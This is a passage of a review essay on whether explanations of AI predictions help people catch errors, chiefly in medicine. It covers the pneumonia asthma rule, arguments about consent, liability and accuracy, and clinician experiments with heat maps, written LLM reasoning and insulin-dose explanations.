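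To support the thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's recommendation, and people with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did let people verify it, and people with the AI outperformed both. In the other three, they outperformed both without being able to verify the recommendation, but they had also done so when shown only the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

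The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgements about which explanations were verifiable, and these are open to dispute. They counted written arguments for trivia answers as verifiable but not those for Bansal's logic questions, although a careful reader can check some of the steps in a logical argument. One of the five successes is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same trivia study among those in which the AI would have done better alone.

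The maze experiments support the thesis, but they suggest that the effort of checking also matters. Written directions contain the same route as a drawn line, so a patient person could use them to check the answer, but they did not reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, and they make two testable predictions. They expect that even a drawing of 90% of the route would help, because little checking would remain. They also expect that a single route would not help people decide which of three exits is nearest, because people would need to see the shortest route to each.

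The meal experiment suggests that a verifiable explanation is not enough if people don't check it. The AI's errors came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could have compared the list with the photograph and noticed that something was missing. Yet when the explanation appeared immediately, they found the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong, far less often than people with no AI.

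An explanation might also help without verifying the answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes reveal errors this obvious, but they think such cases are rare. The diagnosis may also be right despite the bad reason, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from the beginning. Bansal's book reviews are a weaker example. When the AI was wrong about them, highlighting the words behind its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. The researchers think this may be because most of those errors were easy to spot. The benefit was too small to make a significant difference over all the reviews.

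An explanation can help a person check the facts behind a prediction even when nobody can yet verify the prediction itself, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. If an attribution shows that a missed payment lowered a loan applicant's score, the loan officer can look at her payment record. If she never missed one, he has found an error. The experiments with reviews, meals and mazes did not test this use of explanations, because the participants had no outside records to consult.

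## Whether medicine needs explanations or only accuracy

Doctors can usually examine the patient and read her records, so they have outside evidence that the participants in those experiments lacked. They also know enough medicine to ask whether the reason behind a prediction makes sense. The best-known argument for explanations in medicine comes from models that predicted deaths accurately but relied on a pattern that would have endangered patients if it had guided their care.

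### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 out of 1 for ranking patients by risk, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77.

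Another system in the project learned if-then rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, yet the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

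The data were misleading because they recorded who died after treatment but did not include the treatment among the inputs. Suppose that 20 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5 in 100 would die in intensive care. If they all go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5 in 100, well below the average of about 11 in 100 in one of the project's datasets. A model trained on these records rates asthma patients as low-risk. If a hospital sends them home because of that rating, 20 in 100 die.

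The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could correct it in several ways, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they could not find out what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment that made pregnancy look protective. They therefore rejected the networks as too risky and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

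Caruana and colleagues later trained their own interpretable model on one of the project's datasets. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can see such a pattern on the model's graphs and remove it.

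The asthma case is good evidence for examining a model before anyone uses it. It is weaker evidence that doctors need an explanation of each prediction, because the researchers found the problem in a general rule, not in an explanation of one patient's score. A feature attribution might also have revealed the problem, but only to someone who looked at a patient with asthma and wondered why asthma had lowered her predicted risk.

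### Four arguments for explanations

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues examined the question from medical, legal and ethical perspectives in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020). Writers who think medicine needs explanations mostly rely on four arguments, each with two main premises.

| Argument | Premise that few dispute | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | AI will be wrong about some patients | An explanation lets the doctor notice when |
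| Consent | Patients must understand what they agree to | This includes how the AI reached its advice |
| Responsibility | Doctors answer for the advice they follow | They can answer only for advice whose reasons they can assess |
| Liability | The law requires doctors to take reasonable care | Reasonable care requires an explanation of the AI's advice |

The argument from errors is most persuasive when the doctor and the AI disagree. If the AI gives only a diagnosis, she cannot tell whether it has detected something she missed or made a mistake. If an explanation shows that it relied on an old test result, she can order a new test. But in the experiments with members of the public, explanations often failed to reveal errors. Experiments with doctors are needed to find out whether doctors do better with them.

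One objection to the argument from consent is that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, although nobody is sure how it works, and patients consent after hearing about its benefits and risks. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a treatment recommendation can hide value judgements. If a black box recommends chemotherapy, the patient and her doctor may not be able to tell what it assumes about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life.

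Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, attribute this problem to a lack of choice. They propose that the system rank several suitable treatments and describe their risks, so that the patient can choose by her own values. That would help, but the ranking also depends on what the system counts as a good result. A patient who cares most about avoiding pain needs to know if the system ranks treatments by how long people live. The developers can tell her this without explaining any single output, and a list of the inputs that mattered in her case might not reveal it.

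Responsibility is harder to settle by comparing AI with other technology. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand them. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare black-box AI to clinical guidelines, because about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

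Their comparison also has a weakness, because a doctor can read which patients a guideline covers and what it recommends, even if little evidence supports it. She can see, for instance, that it doesn't account for her patient's kidney disease. With a black box, she may not know whether the system took the disease into account. She can still be responsible for deciding to use the system and for how she acts on its advice, but it is less fair to blame her for an error she had no way to notice.

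### What negligence law might require

Under liability law, doctors are negligent if they fall short of the professional standard of care, not simply because a patient comes to harm. Under general principles of German and US law, a doctor could justify using a black-box model if its extra accuracy outweighed the risk of unnoticed errors. Doctors should choose the more accurate model if they can spot its errors from their general medical knowledge, but if they need an explanation to spot them, reasonable care may require a model that provides one, even if it is less accurate.

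The conditions for a duty to use AI would be stricter than those for permission to use it. The system would have to outperform doctors consistently, in independent studies and in real clinics, at a cost the practice could justify. It would also have to fit into doctors' work, which normally means that they can understand its advice well enough to disagree with it. Doctors might not need to understand the advice of an exceptionally accurate black box if the hospital had a procedure for disagreements, such as review by a panel of specialists. These conditions are drawn from general rules on negligence, not from court rulings about AI.

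Doctors could not avoid liability by always following the system. According to a legal analysis that Blackman and Veerapen quote, doctors must exercise independent judgement, and following a wrong prediction is negligent only if the reasons for departing from it were sufficiently obvious to a professional. Another writer they quote fears that a doctor who followed a black box could not defend herself in court, because she could not show that its advice had been reasonable. The reply is that expert witnesses would want to examine how the developers trained and tested the system, and perhaps test it again. A post-hoc explanation of one output would give them little evidence of whether the product was defective.

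### The case for accuracy

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. London argues that doctors know too little about the causes of disease to demand explanations of everything that works. They often have good evidence that a treatment helps but only a weak theory of why. On this view, careful testing is what protects patients, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand means that more of them will be misdiagnosed.

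Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats seemed an obvious treatment after a heart attack, but they increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. An AI explanation that agrees with current medical theory could give a doctor false confidence in the same way.

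Blackman and Veerapen also argue on mathematical grounds that requiring explanations can never improve the best accuracy available, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set. This is true, but it doesn't show that the requirement lowers the best accuracy available, because the best model may be one that people can follow. Developers also have to choose a model using limited data, and they may choose better if they can see what each candidate has learned. In the pneumonia study, the interpretable model was slightly more accurate than the random forest.

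Durán and Jongsma provide a theory of why a doctor can trust a result she cannot explain. They call it computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a system calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors may believe its result if there is enough evidence that the system is reliable, which can be of four kinds:

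- its developers have compared its results with known solutions and experimental data;
- its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model;
- similar methods have a record of success;
- experts have examined and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations only move the problem. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a serious objection to LIME and SHAP but not to interpretable models, which need no second program. Véliz and colleagues also find Durán and Jongsma inconsistent, because they claim that their theory does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

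Even a reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors both want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Neither an explanation of the prediction nor greater accuracy would settle their disagreement about which risk to take.

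Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion to London's for a different reason. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to work for decisions about individual patients. A heat map on a lung scan may highlight a nodule, for example, without showing whether the software responded to its shape, its size or something else in the same place. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about one of her talks, they should help people audit and monitor systems to find biases and flaws, of which the asthma rule is an example.

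*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that such criticism goes too far, and that post-hoc explanations are a useful part of the response to the black box problem even though they cannot solve it alone. This is reasonable for some purposes. An approximate explanation can give a doctor a reason to check a test result, and the check does not depend on the explanation being right.

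### What an accuracy figure leaves out

London replies that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted who dies under the usual treatment, which was the question its data could answer, and was wrong only as a guide to who could safely stay at home. Caruana agrees that the purpose matters. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he describes such a model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. London concludes that developers should test each system for the exact decision it will support.

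The mistaken asthma rule would have made the model look more accurate in the usual test. Developers test a model on patients they held back from training, and the hospitals had given intensive care to the asthma patients in that group too. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk. Developers can find some of these mistakes before a trial by reading the model.

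Accuracy figures are also averages. Suppose a tool is right about 900 of 1,000 patients in a trial. It might be right about 874 of the 950 with a common form of a disease (92%), but only 26 of the 50 with a rare form (52%). The overall figure of 90% would badly mislead a doctor treating someone with the rare form. Separate results for each form would solve this problem without any explanation of the model. Separate results would not help with a patient who differs from the others in a way nobody thought to record, and an explanation might be the only warning in that case.

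Test results may not hold in another place either. Blackman and Veerapen quote a comparison with drugs: doctors often expect a drug to have similar effects outside its trial, but an AI system can do worse at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen respond that an explanation does not make a system work elsewhere, and that doctors can compare their patients with those in the training data. The Thai case seems to support them, since the problem was visible without an explanation and the remedy was better images or a local test.

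A system can also become unreliable as the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that has learned to expect severe cancer in people from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may go on overestimating the danger, and some patients may have unnecessary operations. This is hard to notice because nobody can see that a removed tumour would have done no harm. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, so they too end by asking for better tests, even though they criticise the reliability theory. But an explanation that named the postcode could have alerted a local doctor who knew the factory had closed.

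They also question the comparison between black boxes and drugs. Doctors used aspirin for many years without understanding how it worked, but its mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. People can also choose to build an algorithm that is easier to inspect, whereas they couldn't choose how aspirin works.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes systems less likely to work in new settings or makes doctors and machines decide less well together. A hospital has less need of explanations if it can make systems likely to work in new settings and help doctors and machines decide well together by other means. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about a current patient, and that the best reason to seek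 explanations is to improve the care of future patients.

Neither view covers cases where patients compete for the same treatment. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. If two patients need the only intensive care bed, the one who doesn't get it has a claim to know why. She may want to challenge the decision, and she can't do that with only an accuracy figure. Doctors can give her their reasons if they made the choice themselves, but not if they simply accepted a score.

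### Whether AI faces a double standard

Human experts' decisions are also hard to explain. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and give reasons that occurred to her only afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, reported by Emma Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, supports this. Bonezzi and colleagues think people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, much as people overestimate how well they understand zips and can openers.

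In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects an argument with two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI should be more transparent. The premises imply that this concern is a mistake, but the second premise is doubtful. If doctors and AI are both hard to understand, patients might have reason to want more transparency from both.

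There are also reasons to ask more of AI. Colleagues can often understand a doctor's mistake by asking what she believed and what she was trying to do. If a device fails because of a technical detail, that kind of explanation is not enough, and someone has to find the fault in its design. The asthma rule came from how hospitals had treated patients in the training data, so nobody could have understood it as a doctor's reasoning.

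A faulty model can also affect more patients than a doctor with a bad habit. The doctor's habit affects her own patients, and colleagues with different habits may notice it, while the model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against the demand that AI account for every step of every decision, which no doctor could do, but it is weaker against the demand that someone be able to inspect a model for faults.

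### How opinion divides

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and reviewed 34 publications that argued for a position, published in 25 journals over six years. They sorted the arguments into nine themes, including trust, justice, consent and liability, and found no consensus and no trend over time. One camp follows London and bases trust on reliability. The other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed adding explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

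Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments do not show that explanations are necessary when a doctor makes the decision. They find the case against black boxes compelling when the system decides alone, and complain that many writers treat the two situations as the same. Their review covers arguments published in English-language journals, which may not reflect what most doctors think.

Their distinction is useful, but it assumes that the doctor contributes her own judgement. They expect her to weigh the AI's output against everything else she knows, as she would a colleague's opinion. This is a sensible safeguard if she is about as good as the system or has information the system lacks. It is less clear what she adds if the system is much better than she is.

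### When the system is better than the doctor

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

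Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI surpasses doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors are professionally obliged, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with it. On the very hard cases, a physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would have been right 36 times in 100, compared with 83 for the system. To do better than the system, she would have to overrule it selectively. If she rejected one in ten of its correct diagnoses, she would introduce about eight errors per 100 cases and would have to correct about half of the system's 17 errors to make up for them.

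An explanation would help the doctor only if it showed which diagnoses were wrong, and she may struggle to judge it in cases she usually gets wrong herself. Often she can check the diagnosis another way. If the system suggests a rare infection, a laboratory test may confirm it, whatever the system's reasons. The pneumonia models predicted what would happen to a patient, which no test could confirm before the hospital had to decide. High accuracy therefore reduces the need for explanations more for diagnoses that doctors can test than for predictions they must act on first.

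The other three arguments also change. Even if the diagnosis is almost certainly right, the patient still has to choose a treatment, so consent requires someone to discuss her options and what matters to her. Responsibility moves towards the people who tested the system and decided where to use it, because a doctor who can rarely improve on its diagnoses is a weak safeguard. The law could eventually treat not using such a system as negligent. Simulated cases alone would not meet the conditions for that, because they do not show how well the system works with real patients in a particular hospital.

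### What device regulators ask for

US and EU rules on medical devices require some transparency, but generally not an explanation of every output. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial proportion of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved for sale used black boxes. The article cautions against requiring post-hoc explanations.

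US law is stricter about software that avoids FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise doctors are exempt from medical device rules if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes many AI medical devices as high-risk, with the duties for them due to apply from August 2027. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out that the Act leaves unclear how much transparency is enough, and hope that technical standards will provide the details. A hospital might know what a risk score measures and how often it is wrong, and in that sense be able to interpret it, but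 still be unable to tell a patient why her score is high.

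## What happened when clinicians were given explanations

AI explanations have had mixed results with doctors and nurses, as they have with crowd workers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used an AI system to make decisions. Thirteen of the studies examined how explanations affected the professionals' performance, which improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two.

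This count can't give an average effect, because it treats small and large differences alike. It also combines very different things, because Jackson and colleagues included anything that researchers had described as an explanation. Explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice in two of the reviewed studies and more wrong advice in three. One study found both. The studies may disagree because explanations make both correct and wrong advice more persuasive, as in Bansal's experiment, so their effect depends on how often the AI is right.

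Medical knowledge seems to give some protection. In two studies, experts followed wrong advice less often than less experienced colleagues did. In another, explanations helped experts, but not non-experts, when the AI was unsure of its answer. However, one study found that experts who considered the explanations useful performed worse.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that has learned something wrong. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive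 pulmonary disease was the cause.

Participants first judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six cases with an AI's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw a heat map of the X-ray, a form of saliency map, with each prediction.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own university, Michigan. The heat maps for these patients highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

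| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy with the ordinary model | Change in accuracy with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even the largest gain in that range would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

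The heat maps contained a clue to the bias, but to use it, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bones become less dense with age, and conclude that the model was relying on patients' age. Jabbour told the university that doctors need to understand both an explanation and the message behind it. A written statement that the model had relied on the patient's age would probably have been easier to reject, just as doctors could object to the asthma rule as soon as they read it. The experiment tested only heat maps, so it is weak evidence against explanations in words.

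### A more faithful map for neurosurgeons

Jabbour's biased models were deliberately flawed. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, instead used a model that was correct on 88% of the test scans. For the explanation, they compared 16 methods of making saliency maps and chose the one that scored highest in computer tests of faithfulness to the model.

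Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, looked at 25 MRI scans of brain tumours and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade one. They answered three times for each scan: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a map of the regions that had influenced the AI's answer.

On their own, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on average. The AI's answer raised this to 87.7%, and the map raised it further, to 88.5%. The second increase was not statistically significant, and 88.5% was no better than the AI's own accuracy.

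The map had little effect on individual decisions. After seeing the AI's answer, the surgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions, always to agree with the AI, and 36 of those changes were correct. After seeing the map, they changed 13 more, nine correctly and four wrongly. Jin and colleagues think the maps failed because they gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a surgeon recognise a wrong answer.

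The order of the steps may also have mattered. The surgeons had already given two answers for the same scan when the map appeared, and may have been reluctant to reconsider. An explanation shown together with the AI's answer might have influenced them more, for better or worse.

Most of the time, the surgeons did not want an explanation. Jin and colleagues asked them for each scan whether they wanted one. Twenty-three of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of their scans; five never did, and three always did. They were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. This is a sensible use of their time, but they would miss cases in which they and the AI made the same mistake.

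Accuracy figures raised the surgeons' trust in the AI more than the maps did. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw how well the AI had done on test scans. It was 6.6 after they had used the AI with the maps.

Reviews of results like these can overstate the benefit of explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and report that explained AI had a positive effect on clinicians' decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured it directly. One of their examples is the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the neurosurgeons, but most of that rise came from the AI's answer alone, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the review. The count of 23 is therefore better evidence for AI than for explanations.

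### Written reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give doctors an argument in words, which a heat map cannot. The most favourable result for such explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups of 23 to 30. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed each diagnosis in their own words.

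One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. The third was a chain of thought that led step by step to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the written reasoning were the most accurate group, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw the single diagnosis. The model alone did better than any of the groups. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

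| What radiologists saw | How often the AI was right | Gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy on cases where the AI's outputs were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 77.6% |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 89.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 95.8% |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 94.0% |

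The figures on wrong diagnoses do not fit that conclusion well. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the single diagnosis, and less often than those who saw the ranked list.

The reasoning seems to have made a bigger difference when the AI was right. Radiologists who saw it accepted 91% to 94% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw the single diagnosis. The 94% is for correct diagnoses that came with incorrect reasoning, which should have made the radiologists hesitate more if they were checking it closely. It looks as if the written argument persuaded them, and this helped because the AI was usually right.

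Part of the advantage may come from the model being right slightly more often, rather than from its explanations. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here the model was right about 16 of the 20 patients when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. If the outputs were otherwise equally good, that one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

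To check this, Spitzer and colleagues first adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the written reasoning still did better. They then analysed only the patients for whom the outputs were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. In this group, the advantage of the written reasoning was no longer significant, and the ranked list did slightly better.

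The second check is a fairer comparison but a much weaker test. Judging from the percentages, it seems to include only eight of the 20 patients. Spitzer and colleagues also note that it excludes the patients for whom the AI's help made the most difference. The radiologists who had AI were right about nearly all of the remaining patients, so the AI probably was too. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

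The experiment is good evidence that the format of AI advice affects what doctors do with it. It is weaker evidence that explanations help, because the formats differed in length, the number of diagnoses and how often the AI was right. A cleaner experiment would show every doctor the same diagnoses, some right and some wrong, but include the reasoning for only half of the doctors.

The ranked lists seem to have led radiologists to settle on a diagnosis too early, even though doctors routinely list possible diagnoses to avoid doing so. For three of the seven patients whose first listed diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list, yet radiologists mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. But each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always for the same patients,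 so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

### Insulin doses and false explanations

Most of the experiments concern diagnosis, but *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a treatment decision, how much insulin to give hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system recommends a dose and lists the ten factors that influenced it most, such as an earlier blood sugar reading. It calculates their influence with a method related to SHAP that also covers pairs of factors.

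In a study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The study compared their choices with doses set by three specialists.

| What clinicians saw | Average error in insulin units | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.2 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.8 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.5 |

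The improvement from the first row to the last was statistically significant, but the part that came with the explanation was not. Only the junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, became significantly more accurate, while both junior and senior clinicians became more confident. The clinicians saw the same cases three times, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

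In ten more cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the factors and their effects. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. This shows that the content of the explanations influenced clinicians, not just having one, and that junior clinicians, who gained most from good explanations, were the least able to recognise bad ones.

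The way the developers made the good explanations could hide the model's mistakes. After specialists reviewed the explanations, the developers adjusted the explanation method until its output agreed with medical knowledge. For instance, they made it less likely to report that a rise in blood sugar had lowered the dose. They applied these limits only to the explanations, not to the model that chose the dose, so if the model did lower a dose for that reason, the explanation might not show it. Similar limits on an explanation method might have concealed the asthma rule.

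### What clinicians prefer

Several studies have asked clinicians which explanations they prefer. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients whom a model had rated as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the clinicians saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and an if-then rule. Feature attributions did best on every measure, including trust in the model and understanding of it. Nearly half of the clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together.

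Brown and colleagues did not measure whether any of the explanations improved decisions. All five patients were meant to look high-risk, so the study could not show whether an explanation clinicians liked would also help them notice a false alarm.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, looked at predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Half of the predictions they saw were wrong. They saw three types of explanation for each patient and preferred SHAP, mainly because it was simple. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

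That figure is worrying, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the agreement, because nobody saw the predictions without them. Each clinician also saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have encouraged trust. And a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, so a clinician who agreed with it may sometimes have had good medical reasons.

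Clinicians' opinions of an explanation seem to be a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the radiologist experiment, participants rated all three formats as similarly helpful, although accuracy differed between formats. In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood explanations. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but had no significant effect on trust.

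In the same review, the results depended heavily on what was measured. Clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of the 22 studies where they were asked directly, and explanations increased trust in 24 of 33. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of these, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. Both studies where they helped used designs intended to prevent blind acceptance, such as showing contrasting explanations.

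Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 involved ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, a rating they automatically gave to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

### Explanations in real care

Very little of this research took place while clinicians were treating patients. Only two of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed were done during patient care, and 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers wrote or controlled. The insulin system has been in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, but the experiment on its explanations used patients' records.

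Ud Din and colleagues found one study that tested explainable AI in an emergency department. Forty-five physicians received predictions with heat maps while they worked. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

Jackson and colleagues cite two other AI deployments with similar results, one of them a randomised trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients did no better. This is the opposite of the overreliance that many of the experiments found. A doctor responsible for a real patient may be more cautious than one completing a survey. If so, explanations might do more good in hospitals by persuading doctors to accept correct advice than by exposing errors. However, these deployments did not compare AI with and without explanations.

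Explanations are also rare in some of the places where they might matter most. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for portable equipment such as handheld ultrasound, which health workers use where specialists are scarce. Fifteen did not mention explainability. Two showed explanations to the people using the equipment, and none tested whether those people understood or acted on them. In 13 studies, non-specialists did work that normally requires a specialist, sometimes after as little as half an hour of training. These non-specialists may be even less able than junior doctors to recognise a false explanation.

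None of the 20 studies measured patient outcomes. The other reviews don't describe any trial that compared patients' health when doctors had an AI with explanations and when they had the same AI without them.

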